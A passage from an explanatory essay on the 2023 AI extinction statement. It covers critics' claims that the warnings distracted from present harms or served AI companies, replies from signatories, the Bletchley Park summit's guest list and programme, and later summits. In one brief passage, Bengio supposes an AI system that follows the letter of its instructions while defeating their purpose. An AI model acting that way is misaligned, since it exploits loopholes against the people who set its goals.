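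Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, made several criticisms. She co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies AI policy, and left Google in 2019 after organising staff against a military contract. When Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in May to warn about AI, she told Fast Company that his alarm distracted from more pressing threats. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* summarises a later interview in which she raised the charge of privilege, contrasting the harm that marginalised people suffer now with the possible harm to very powerful people. Her best-known remark, to Wong, is about regulation instead: "A fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story is being used to hijack attention" from the problem that regulators need to solve.

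Deborah Raji, a Mozilla fellow who studies algorithmic bias, told Wong that the science-fiction narrative distracted from problems people could start solving at once. She also complained that people listen to Altman even though what he says has little to do with how the harms really happen. Her concern was about who gets heard, and it would remain even if Altman knew a great deal about bias. Wong added an argument from self-interest, that today's harms are easy to ignore because they mostly fall on marginalised communities, while the collapse of civilisation would hurt the privileged too.

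The security expert Bruce Schneier, who signed the statement and regretted it within two days, later made a harsher version of the charge. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) still thought catastrophic risk worth worrying about, mainly because AI and robots act directly on the physical world and one flaw can affect every copy of a system. But he wrote that he should learn not to sign group statements. By October he had co-written an essay, posted on Schneier on Security (2023), that repeated the complaint about longtermists sacrificing people alive today. Its evidence about particular rich longtermists is thin, since much of it is what Musk "reportedly" believes and what people say about another donor.

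Other critics accused the signatories of hype without criticizing their social position. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The same article quotes the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who compared the signatories to someone shouting "hold me back!" before a fight he doesn't want. He still thought most of them meant well.

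In a June editorial, the journal Nature told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today, and called narratives about existential risk fearmongering (quoted in Price and Connelly, 2023, *Nature and the Machines*). Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, made a similar complaint in New Scientist that month. She found the claims frightening because they were "significantly reshaping and redirecting conversations about the impacts of AI", not because they were true.

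Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, disputed the meaning of "existential". In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023), an extract from her book *Unmasking AI*, she wrote that she did not believe AI systems by themselves threatened humanity as superintelligent agents. A false match in a police search or a self-driving car that fails to see pedestrians can already put someone's life at risk. In Strickland's *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, she said the existential risk that concerned her was being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. She included people whom AI kills slowly by keeping them from health care, housing or work.

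She also objected that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention, which is the plainest form of the distraction claim. She could hold these views without thinking that Hinton or Altman was insincere. Like many safety advocates, she opposed giving AI systems the power to decide whom to kill.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng disagreed with the statement without questioning anyone's motives. He began his letter *Existential Risk?* by saying that scientists he respected had signed the statement, and then asked for a conversation about realistic risks.

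### How a warning could pay

The charge that the extinction statement served AI companies usually has three parts, each describing a different way the companies gain. The parts predict different behaviour, and a company could benefit in one of these ways without the others.

The first explanation is advertising, which Kapoor and Narayanan had already seen in the pause letter. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, told Heaven (2023), in *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*, that "if you want people to think what you're working on is powerful," you should make them afraid of it. An investor who hears that a product might end civilisation may conclude that it can also handle ordinary business tasks. Bender, Whittaker and an essay in Undark gave the same explanation.

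If this is right, companies should warn most when they have something to sell and when buyers value power above reliability. The timing in 2023 fits, since OpenAI had just launched its most successful product. But Altman had written about the threat before he helped found OpenAI, as Wong acknowledged, so he can't have invented it to sell ChatGPT. Comparisons with other industries also give the claim little support. Kayser-Bril (2026) restates the interest claim in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the watchdog AlgorithmWatch. He compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which denied the harm and asked for more research. He calls the AI companies' approach radically new and notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks. Arms manufacturers do advertise destruction, but their customers expect to control it, whereas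 the warning about AI is that nobody may be able to control it.

The second step is regulatory capture. Suppose a government requires a licence, and the testing and legal work cost $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $5 billion would spend 0.2% of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $5 million could not pay at all. The large company might therefore welcome the rule despite its cost. Meyer (2023) reports in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized* that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wanted people to build AI as fast as possible, warned in June 2023 that regulation could create a cartel of "government-blessed A.I. vendors" protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. Whittaker expected the companies to hollow out any new agency from within, and called the proposal for one "an attempt at regulatory sabotage".

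Andreessen and Whittaker agreed about the motive, but he expected rules strict enough to keep small companies out, while she expected rules too weak to restrain large ones. The leading companies would probably ask for demanding licences that apply widely if he is right, whereas if she is right they would ask for an agency with few powers and try to write its rules themselves.

The evidence from 2023 fits Whittaker's version better. Altman and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) eight days before the extinction statement. It proposed an international inspectorate for the most capable systems, but no licences or audits for companies and open-source projects below a high threshold. A company trying to shut out small rivals is unlikely to have asked for that exemption, although the proposal would still create a barrier for anyone trying to catch up with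 the leading companies.

The third step moves scrutiny from the present to the future. Jenna Burrell, research director at Data & Society, told Heaven that she suspected the threat of real constraints had pushed people to take a position, because a superintelligent machine is terrifying but "clearly not something that's happened yet". *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* (Burrell, 2023) borrows an idea from Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell, who described technologists' habit of talking about a future just around the corner. The habit excuses them from responsibility for what their products do today. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said that people like Altman "position accountability right out into the future". The Undark essay predicted that in return companies would have to pay for vague white papers, workshops led by philosophers, and donations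 to sympathetic laboratories, all far cheaper than dealing with lost jobs or environmental damage.

If this account is right, companies should favour rules about future systems and resist rules about the ones they already sell. Altman's remarks in London fit that pattern, but the strongest evidence for the interest claim from that period is OpenAI's lobbying. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union the year before to soften its AI Act, arguing in a document sent to officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. The company was asking for lighter treatment of a product it already sold while its chief executive publicly called for regulation.

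Kayser-Bril also notes that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement in a speech and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had agreed to in the United States. He writes that she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. This sequence suggests that the statement helped the companies, but von der Leyen could have had other reasons for wanting a weaker law, such as worries about European competitiveness, and the Act still became law in 2024. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was any secret agreement. He thinks the executives probably noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

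That account is more plausible than a plot, and it also fits signatories who had nothing to sell. Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", a term Andreessen used in his essay. In parts of the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported the same laws because they profited when the shops were shut. The newsletter Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* described the AI debate in these terms, with some people who had reached their conclusions in good faith and others who exploited them. So the statement could have served the companies even if most signatories didn't intend it to.

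### The replies

Hendrycks answered the distraction claim on the day the statement came out. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. In the press release he listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks governments already had to address.

His organisation, the Center for AI Safety, supported this with more specific proposals the following week. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reported that the Center had endorsed several policies from the AI ethics community. One, from an open letter by the AI Now Institute, would make developers legally liable for harm their systems cause, from copyright infringement to help with chemical weapons. Another would let people override a system's decisions. These rules would apply to products already on sale, and the third step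 of the interest claim is that the warnings displace rules of this kind. The endorsement is good evidence about the Center's aims, but not about Altman's.

Bengio had to answer Petty in person and was annoyed. He told Democracy Now! that her accusation was "just false", since he had spent years working on the social effects of AI. He had helped write the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for developing AI responsibly, and had set up a human rights group at Mila. He had also pushed for years to hold a leading machine-learning conference in Africa, and it met in Rwanda that spring. His record refutes the blind-spot claim about him, but Petty was talking about a group, and his record doesn't show that she was wrong about the other members.

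He had two better arguments about distraction. The first is that new regulators, monitoring and controls on access would help with every kind of AI risk. The second is that the risks are connected. If disinformation destabilises democracy, that is bad in itself and also leaves a country less able to handle a later catastrophe. By this argument, existential risk is itself a reason to protect elections.

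Bengio explained loss of control by comparing AI systems with companies. Society wants useful goods from a company but can't specify them exactly, so it tells the company to maximise profit within the law. The company then finds loopholes or, worse, influences the law. An AI system could likewise follow the letter of its instructions and defeat their purpose. His example is therefore close to regulatory capture, which the critics feared. Anyone who thinks governments struggle to control OpenAI has some reason to ask how they would control an AI system that was better at finding loopholes.

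Tegmark, on the same programme, said that worrying about one risk at the expense of the other was like stopping work on cancer because it distracts from strokes, and that quarrels between two groups trying to rein in large technology companies help the companies' lobbyists. Petty agreed that cooperation was needed but said that the ethics side had never refused it. She said that companies had closed their ethics teams and that Google had dismissed Gebru. Google maintained that Gebru had resigned.

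Bengio and Whittaker also agreed on a technical fact but drew opposite conclusions from it. Whittaker told Wong that GPT-4 was "just more data and parameters" and gave no reason for alarm, because the way such systems work had not fundamentally changed. Bengio said that the methods were not very different from those of a few years earlier and that most of the surprising progress had come from scale. This alarmed him because companies could keep increasing the scale, and the progress described in the previous section shows that he was right about that.

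Price and Connelly, who had both held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to Nature with an argument much like Hendrycks's about black swans, but they gave a figure for the risk that people could safely ignore. They used commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone. They thought it irresponsible to dismiss the subject, because Nature could not possibly have shown that the risk was below that limit. They also advised decision-makers to expect attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, and to disregard those attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

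Their main example was the space shuttle Challenger. The night before the launch in January 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues argued for hours that cold weather would make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. The example is a good reply to Nature but a poor defence of the executives. Boisjoly wanted to stop the launch, whereas Altman signed a warning and kept releasing AI products, so his motives do affect how much his signature is worth. The comparison works better for Hinton, who left Google so that he could speak freely about the risk, according to Fortune (2026).

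The simplest reply to the charge that the statement served AI companies is that most of the academics who signed it would gain nothing if OpenAI's value doubled. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, counted more than 100 professors of AI among the signatories, and the press release also lists scholars of pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. These academics could gain in other ways, since a professor who studies catastrophic risk may attract grants and attention when the subject becomes fashionable. An article in Fast Company made this kind of argument about the philosopher William MacAskill, suggesting that his 2022 book on longtermism needed a threat that was neither obvious nor absurd, and that AI fitted. But any academic who thinks their subject is important could have such a motive, including those who study bias. It also can't explain why scientists such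 as Hinton and Bengio, who were already famous, changed their minds in early 2023.

### Executives who called it a distraction

Some people with large stakes in AI companies dismissed the warnings as nonsense, in nearly the same words as the critics. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, said that debating a takeover by superintelligent AI was "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space". Mollman (2023) reports in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’* that Gomez wanted to talk about large numbers of fake accounts making an opinion look popular, and about chatbots giving medical advice without a doctor's supervision.

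No leader of Meta signed the statement, as the Center noted in its press release. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, called the predictions of doom "preposterously ridiculous". In November 2023 Nick Clegg, the company's president of global affairs, said that speculative and "somewhat futuristic predictions" should not crowd out more immediate challenges.

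This fits poorly with the third step of the interest claim. Few companies had more to fear from scrutiny of misinformation and other present harms than Meta, the owner of Facebook. If the claim were right, Meta should have been eager to shift attention to extinction, but it did the opposite. Its product better explains its position, because Meta was giving its models away for others to download, and strict rules for powerful models would have threatened that. Cohere's customers were companies looking for a dependable tool, and talk of extinction was unlikely to help sales.

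Each executive's opinion suited his own company. That is a reason to be suspicious of executives in general, but not to believe Clegg over Altman. A critic who discounts the warning because OpenAI profits from it should discount Gomez's reassurance for the same reason.

### What the companies and their critics did in 2026

Three events in the autumn of 2026 provide a later test. On 16 October Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Under it, outside evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which is hard to do for a danger nobody has seen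 before. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The draft supports Whittaker's version of the interest claim, because a company whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement was privately offering legislators a law that would rarely restrict it. The draft counts against Andreessen's version, because rules this light would not keep competitors out. The people who objected were safety advocates, whom those making the interest claim sometimes describe as the companies' helpers.

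The second event makes that role even harder to believe. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The complaint, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Tegmark signed, along with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI to advance faster. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

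The organisation that had published Amodei's signature in 2023 was now attacking his company as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its complaint was close to the question Bender had asked him and the others at the time. The statement is strong evidence against the idea that the Center works for the industry as a whole, though a sceptic could answer that the attack helped Anthropic's rivals. OpenAI's nonprofit arm had given the Center money in 2023 and 2024, and Musk's company xAI named Hendrycks as an adviser when it launched in July 2023. But the grants were small, and the signatories included people who disagree about almost everything else in AI. The statement supports the charge against Anthropic, however, because a company that gives up its promise to pause commits itself to less when it issues warnings.

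The third event was a lawsuit that the consumer-rights group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the AI division of SpaceX. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by company leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

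This is evidence against the advertising step, or at least against the idea that such advertising carries no risk. Tobacco companies spent decades publicly denying what their own scientists had told them, partly because an admission would have helped people sue. The AI executives made their admission in public, and their opponents are now using it against them. The evidence would be stronger if the executives had expected this in 2023, but nobody knows whether they did. The court may also reject the case. Meta is a defendant too, although its leaders refused to sign and called the fears ridiculous, so signing may have added little legal risk.

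## The Bletchley Park guest list and its critics

The argument about privilege turned to invitations with the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Unlike a warning about AI, which anyone could publish, this discussion of what to do about AI was open only to those the British government chose. Critics could now examine the guest list and programme as well as the wording of a letter.

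### About 100 places

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, appointed Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford to organise the summit. Black was a civil servant on leave at Oxford, and Clifford was chief executive of Entrepreneur First, which invests in new technology companies.

In early October Clifford wrote on X that only about 100 people would attend. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), he attributed the limit to Bletchley Park's small size and the organisers' wish for a tightly focused meeting. Many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but Clifford said the only companies there would be those "building the most powerful models". He said he wanted to scrutinise them, not to "pull up the drawbridge" behind them.

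The test for everyone else was vaguer. In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction to the event, the UK government promised to bring together a small number of countries, companies, academics and civil society representatives "who have already done thinking in this area". People already in the debate could easily meet that standard, but a warehouse union would have had more trouble, even if its members knew a lot about the software that directs their work.

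The organisers also kept the list private until the day before the summit opened. About two weeks before the summit, The Citizens, a nonprofit that works on democracy and data rights, asked the responsible department who was coming. Officials replied that it was "entirely normal" not to confirm attendees so far ahead, according to Byline Times' *Transparency Seems to Die a Death at the Government’s AI Summit*. The UK government added the list to its website on 31 October, naming organisations but not the people they were sending.

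### The letter to the prime minister

On 30 October, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Three groups coordinated it: Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 British unions; and Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights.

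Cantwell-Corn, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, listed human rights groups such as Amnesty International and Liberty among the signatories, along with Mozilla, the AI Now Institute and several of the world's largest union federations. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* put the membership of the American AFL-CIO at 12.5 million, the European Trade Union Confederation at 45 million and the International Trade Union Confederation at 191 million. These figures overlap because national federations belong to the international ones, and a union can sign a letter without consulting each member. The signatories could still claim to represent far more working people than any company or institute on the guest list.

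In the text, which the TUC published in full, they complained that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and involved civil society only selectively. They called it a closed-door event that dwelt on remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their own examples were employees fired by an algorithm, loan applicants judged by their postcode, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing. They also mentioned artists and small businesses losing out to a handful of large companies.

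The letter combined the membership, interest and distraction claims in a few paragraphs, but the signatories' request was modest. They wanted the people most exposed to AI's harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the follow-up work. They didn't ask Sunak to cancel the event or drop catastrophic risk from the programme. They argued that dealing with today's harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

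Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said more bluntly that it shouldn't just be "tech bros and politicians" who shape the future of AI. She and the other signatories wrote before the government had published the guest list, so they could not have counted the guests. Some signatories, including the AI Now Institute, had places at the summit, so resentment at being left out cannot explain every signature.

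### Who was on the list

The UK government's list has 120 entries, not counting Britain. The government sorted them into companies, countries, multilateral organisations, and a combined category of academia and civil society. The table uses the same categories but splits the last one into three.

| Group | Entries | Share of the 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 33.3% |
| Governments | 27 | 22.5% |
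| Civil society | 20 | 16.7% |
| Universities | 17 | 14.2% |
| Other research bodies | 9 | 7.5% |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 5.8% |

A school or centre inside a university counts as a university here, so Oxford appears three times and Stanford twice. "Other research bodies" are academies, independent research institutes and public research programmes, such as the Royal Society and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state funder that Clifford chaired. The rest are civil society, a term used loosely to include think tanks and grantmakers as well as campaigners.

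Several entries could be classified differently. Cohere for AI was the research arm of a company, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights belongs to the African Union. Moving both would cut civil society to 18 entries, or 15%, and raise companies to 41, or 34%. A stricter definition of a company lowers the companies' share to 28% of the whole list. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 34 technology companies among the 40 and classed the rest as trade bodies and the like. Half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States. Companies are not a majority under any of these classifications, and the combined academic and civil society category is larger than the company category.

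Safety and ethics organisations received roughly equal numbers of invitations. Of the 20 civil society entries, about seven mainly study or fund work on severe risks, including the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. About seven work mainly on rights and present harms, including the Algorithmic Justice League, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. The other six, such as Brookings and the RAND Corporation, are hard to classify. Someone else might classify two or three of the organisations differently.

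The list contains no trade union, however, and this is where the open letter was strongest. The size of the building is a poor excuse, because the organisers could have given a union one of the places that went to companies outside their own rule. Clifford had said that companies would get in only if they built the most powerful models, yet the list includes Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments; Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers; and Darktrace, a cybersecurity company.

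Few of the governments on the guest list were from poorer regions. Three of the 27 were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), and Brazil was the only one listed from Latin America, though Chile also attended and joined the declaration.

The count is a useful test of the membership claim only if the comparison group is right, and here that group is people with direct experience of AI systems. The claim holds on that comparison, because workers and benefit claimants had no organisations of their own at Bletchley Park, and professional researchers and advocates spoke for them.

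### The programme and the second day

The UK government's programme for the first day began with four roundtables on risk. Three dealt with misuse, such as biological and cyber attacks, unpredictable leaps in what AI systems can do, and loss of human control. The fourth, on integrating AI into society, had to cover election disruption, bias, crime, online safety and global inequality. Three of the four were thus about severe dangers from more capable systems, though the session on unpredictable leaps is a doubtful case, since a leap in capability could lead to many kinds of harm. Without it, there were two sessions on severe dangers and one on everything in the critics' letter.

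Four more roundtables covered what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do, and a panel discussed AI in education. No session description mentions jobs or working conditions.

The discussions were broader than their titles suggest. According to the chairs' summaries, collected in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the group on society concluded that AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The group on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. Seven months after the pause letter, its members thought a pause in some kinds of development might be suitable. The scientists' group warned about concentrated power and wanted to hear from the public. None of the eight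 chairs came from an AI company. Four were ministers or government advisers, and one of the others, Marietje Schaake of Stanford, signed a letter criticising the summit on the same day.

The second day was much smaller and produced the summit's most concrete agreement. Clifford described the day to MPs a week later, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Sunak met "like-minded" governments and nine developers, and all nine developers agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. China's minister was in a separate meeting. The agreement was voluntary, and Clifford acknowledged that a company could in theory withdraw the next day.

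Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, joined a meeting with Sunak and the companies. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak* (2023), she called herself "one of woefully few civil society voices" there. Another institute page, *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*, puts the number of civil society representatives at three. Nine developers were present, so companies outnumbered civil society representatives three to one, compared with two to one on the full guest list. Kak argued that a few companies were gaining too much power by controlling chips, cloud computing and data. She welcomed testing before release but called the companies' promise fragile until lawmakers made it binding.

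Even the second day's ratio is weak evidence of influence, because the list gives the United States and University College Cork one line each. Officials had started negotiating with AI companies in the summer, and before the guests arrived, three leading laboratories had agreed to give the government access to their models. A company that had already settled the terms of its testing would lose little by meeting 20 critics. To measure influence, a researcher would need drafts of the agreements, records of meetings and evidence of who got which sentence changed.

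Without such records, outsiders relied on weaker clues. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* noted that the official term "frontier AI" echoed the name of the industry's own body, the Frontier Model Forum. That may reflect the industry's influence, or only the shared vocabulary of a small field. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), a commentary on the University of Southampton's website, partly attributed the shift towards catastrophic risk to American technology companies' growing role in setting the agenda. It also treated the companies' involvement as a benefit, since rules they reject are unlikely to work.

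### A second letter, from inside

On the first day of the summit, some of the guests published their own criticism, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). It lists seven organisations and five individuals, including Schaake and Deborah Raji, although Scientific American reported that 11 organisations had signed.

The signatories wrote that fears about frontier models might have prompted the summit, but that existing systems were already harming people. They wanted governments to start by enforcing existing laws, and then to introduce independent testing at every stage of a system's development and use, legal liability, ways for people to get redress, and regulators with the power to punish. They insisted that companies could not be allowed to mark their own homework. Sunak used nearly the same phrase at his closing press conference to explain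 why the state needed its own AI Safety Institute.

This document is more practical than the letter of 30 October, and it makes the better argument about time. Its signatories wrote that a society without the institutions to handle present problems would be "underprepared for the problems of tomorrow". For example, a country that cannot investigate a biased benefits system probably has few inspectors who could investigate a dangerous frontier model. The signatories also admitted that, as the few people the government had invited, they could not speak for the many communities that AI affects, particularly outside the Global North.

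Another signatory, Chinasa Okolo of the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that the main conversations had left out the harm done to data labellers. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote Stochastic Parrots and was in the United States that week, made a more radical complaint. So many companies had readily accepted a risk-based approach that she had begun to worry even a broader list of risks would suit them. She wanted governments to start from people's rights and how to protect them. Her suspicion is understandable, but the companies' acceptance proves little, since they might also accept a sensible rule.

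### The organisers' reply

The UK government had given its main answer before either letter appeared, in its introduction to the summit. It wrote that it did not want to minimise misinformation, bias, discrimination or mass automation, but that existing international processes and each country's domestic work were the best places to deal with them. The OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 were already working on AI. The summit would avoid duplicating their efforts and concentrate on misuse and loss of control, the risks the government considered most likely to come from frontier AI.

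Dividing the work like this is reasonable in principle, but it only works if somebody is dealing with the issues the summit left out. When Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official, appeared before MPs on 8 November, the committee was not convinced that anybody was. Greg Clark, the chairman, brought up Britain's standard for recording how public bodies use algorithms. It was voluntary, it had produced only six reports in more than a year, and the government's main policy paper on AI regulation did not mention it. Mian agreed that the standard needed more work. Asked why the government had not proposed an AI law, he said that officials had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed.

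Mian also rejected the idea that civil society cared about the present while companies and technical groups cared about extinction. He told the MPs this dichotomy was "massively oversold", and the even split in the guest list supports him. Clifford denied that the summit had left out bias. The AI Safety Institute had shown one roundtable that a language model gave less ambitious advice when the user's words suggested a working-class background. The example was well chosen, given the TUC's complaint, but it was one presentation in a two-day meeting.

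The 28 countries and the European Union that attended agreed on a text broader than the programme. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) mentions the critics' subjects, including human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, and affirms "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but doesn't use the words "existential" or "extinction". The Conversation's *Bletchley declaration* expressed hope that this was an admission that the focus on existential risk had been too narrow, but both items on the declaration's list of future work concern frontier risks.

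Ciaran Martin, who had run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and attended the first day, gave the fullest defence of the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He pointed out that nobody had held such a meeting in the internet's early days, and that people have suffered cyber attacks and online abuse as a result. He thought Sunak was right to invite China, because global rules would mean little without it. He answered the complaint that someone could have organised a better summit by saying that the alternative was no summit.

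That last reply is weaker than the rest, because the critics were asking for changes to the guest list and programme, which Sunak could have made, rather than choosing between this summit and none. Martin himself conceded that the right people were "of course not" all there, that the discussion risked looking Anglo-American, and that governments had to avoid regulatory capture by the technology giants.

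Martin also shared the critics' fear of distraction. Ten or twenty years earlier, he wrote, governments had worried in good faith about a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, and had paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data every day. He had seen this from inside government, and he had no grudge against the organisers. But his comparison assumes that an AI catastrophe will also be a false alarm, which is what the two sides disagree about.

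### People on both sides

Some people supported both the warnings and the complaints about them. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of language models, signed the pause letter in March. He wrote in *The Open Letter Controversy* that many of its signatories worried at least as much about short-term risk as about long-term risk. He did not think language models were close to human-level intelligence, but he wanted to stop companies from releasing unreliable systems to millions of people with hardly any regulation. By November he had also signed the civil society letter. In *The UK AI Summit*, he called it perhaps historic and wrote that "we can't let big tech call all the shots".

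Marcus's two signatures are consistent, because someone who distrusts AI companies can want them both to slow down and to have less say over the rules. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, did something similar when it signed the second letter.

The UK government had tried to hear from people outside the summit through meetings held beforehand, 24 by its count, with hundreds of participants. Officials wrote in their own summary that participants broadly agreed with the frontier risks on the programme but also raised deepfakes, lost jobs and bias. They warned that the summary was not a consensus.

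Independent groups organised the AI Fringe, a separate set of events that covered subjects beyond frontier AI and gave a platform to communities usually left out of such discussions. Connected by Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute helped produce its report, but so did Faculty, an AI company that had a place at the summit.

The most interesting of these efforts was the People's Panel on AI, because its 11 members had no professional stake in the argument. The Sortition Foundation chose them at random to reflect the country's mix of ages, ethnic groups, places and levels of deprivation. JRF's *Let's give people power over AI* describes how they spent four days attending Fringe sessions, questioning experts, trying AI tools and watching the summit's livestream. Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists their seven recommendations, including a global governing body, retraining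 partly funded by employers, and a device similar to an aircraft's flight recorder for AI models, so that investigators could see what went wrong.

Three of the panel's seven recommendations would give citizens a formal role in governing AI. That is not very surprising, because Connected by Data, which helped run the panel, campaigns for such a role. In their more revealing review of the week, the members said they had wanted to hear more about AI's current harms, especially through social media, about how much power technologists hold, and about practical ways to stop AI becoming a weapon of mass destruction. They were glad that the declaration took safety seriously.

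Eleven people cannot represent a country, and their four days with experts had probably changed their minds about some things. But they were randomly chosen, and they asked for more attention to both kinds of risk. If only privileged people had the freedom to worry about catastrophe, such a group should have shown little interest in it.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain hosted the next summit in May 2024, partly online. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* called it a "mini summit" and listed its subjects as safety, innovation and inclusivity. The leaders' session was subtitled "towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future", according to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). But the UK government's list of participants names only 20 governments, including both hosts, compared with 28 at Bletchley, counting Britain. Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil, which attended Bletchley,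 are not on the list, leaving Rwanda as the only African government and none from Latin America. The list may be incomplete, because the programme said representatives of 30 countries would attend the ministers' session.

The AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, had far more participants than the Bletchley Park summit. *AI Action Summit*, by TEDIC, a Latin American digital-rights group that took part, put attendance at more than 1,000, while Scientific American had estimated about 150 at Bletchley. According to a joint statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada, participants in Paris came from more than 100 countries, and the priorities were the public interest and closing digital divides.

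Campaigners were also dissatisfied with the larger Paris summit in 2025, which suggests that the complaint in 2023 was not only about numbers. Before the Paris summit, Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI governance* (2025), an appeal with more than 40 supporters, called for civil society to have a more meaningful part in governing AI. Afterwards, DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) concluded that, despite the emphasis on inclusion, there had been "limited opportunities for stakeholders".

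Some of this follows from limited speaking time. If a summit has 12 hours of discussion over two days, an equal split gives each of 150 guests almost five minutes to speak, and each of 1,000 guests about 43 seconds. Most people at a larger meeting will only listen, and the hosts will still negotiate the important agreements in a smaller group.

Paris also drew a complaint that nobody had made about Bletchley. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group that had signed the letter to Sunak, objected to an "uncritical embrace of AI's potential", a flurry of investment announcements and a shift towards deregulation. In *AI Summit* (2025), the group called for rules based firmly on human rights. It had blamed too much talk of catastrophe for crowding out people's rights in 2023, but in Paris talk of growth crowded them out. This suggests that removing extinction from the agenda does not by itself make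 room for discussion of present harms.

India co-hosted the Paris summit and held the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. After Bletchley, Martin had predicted that governments with large populations would not follow London and Washington, and he had named India as one that knew its market power. The choice of host partly met the request in the guests' letter for more voices from outside the Global North. But a national government can represent its country's interests without including the data labellers and dismissed workers whom the 2023 signatories had in mind.

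## Who signed the warnings, and their reasons

Critics of the two warnings usually generalised about the signatories from a few famous names. But tens of thousands of people signed the pause letter, and few readers would have recognised most of them. The membership and blind-spot claims could be true of the famous signatories without being true of the rest.

### Counting the signatures

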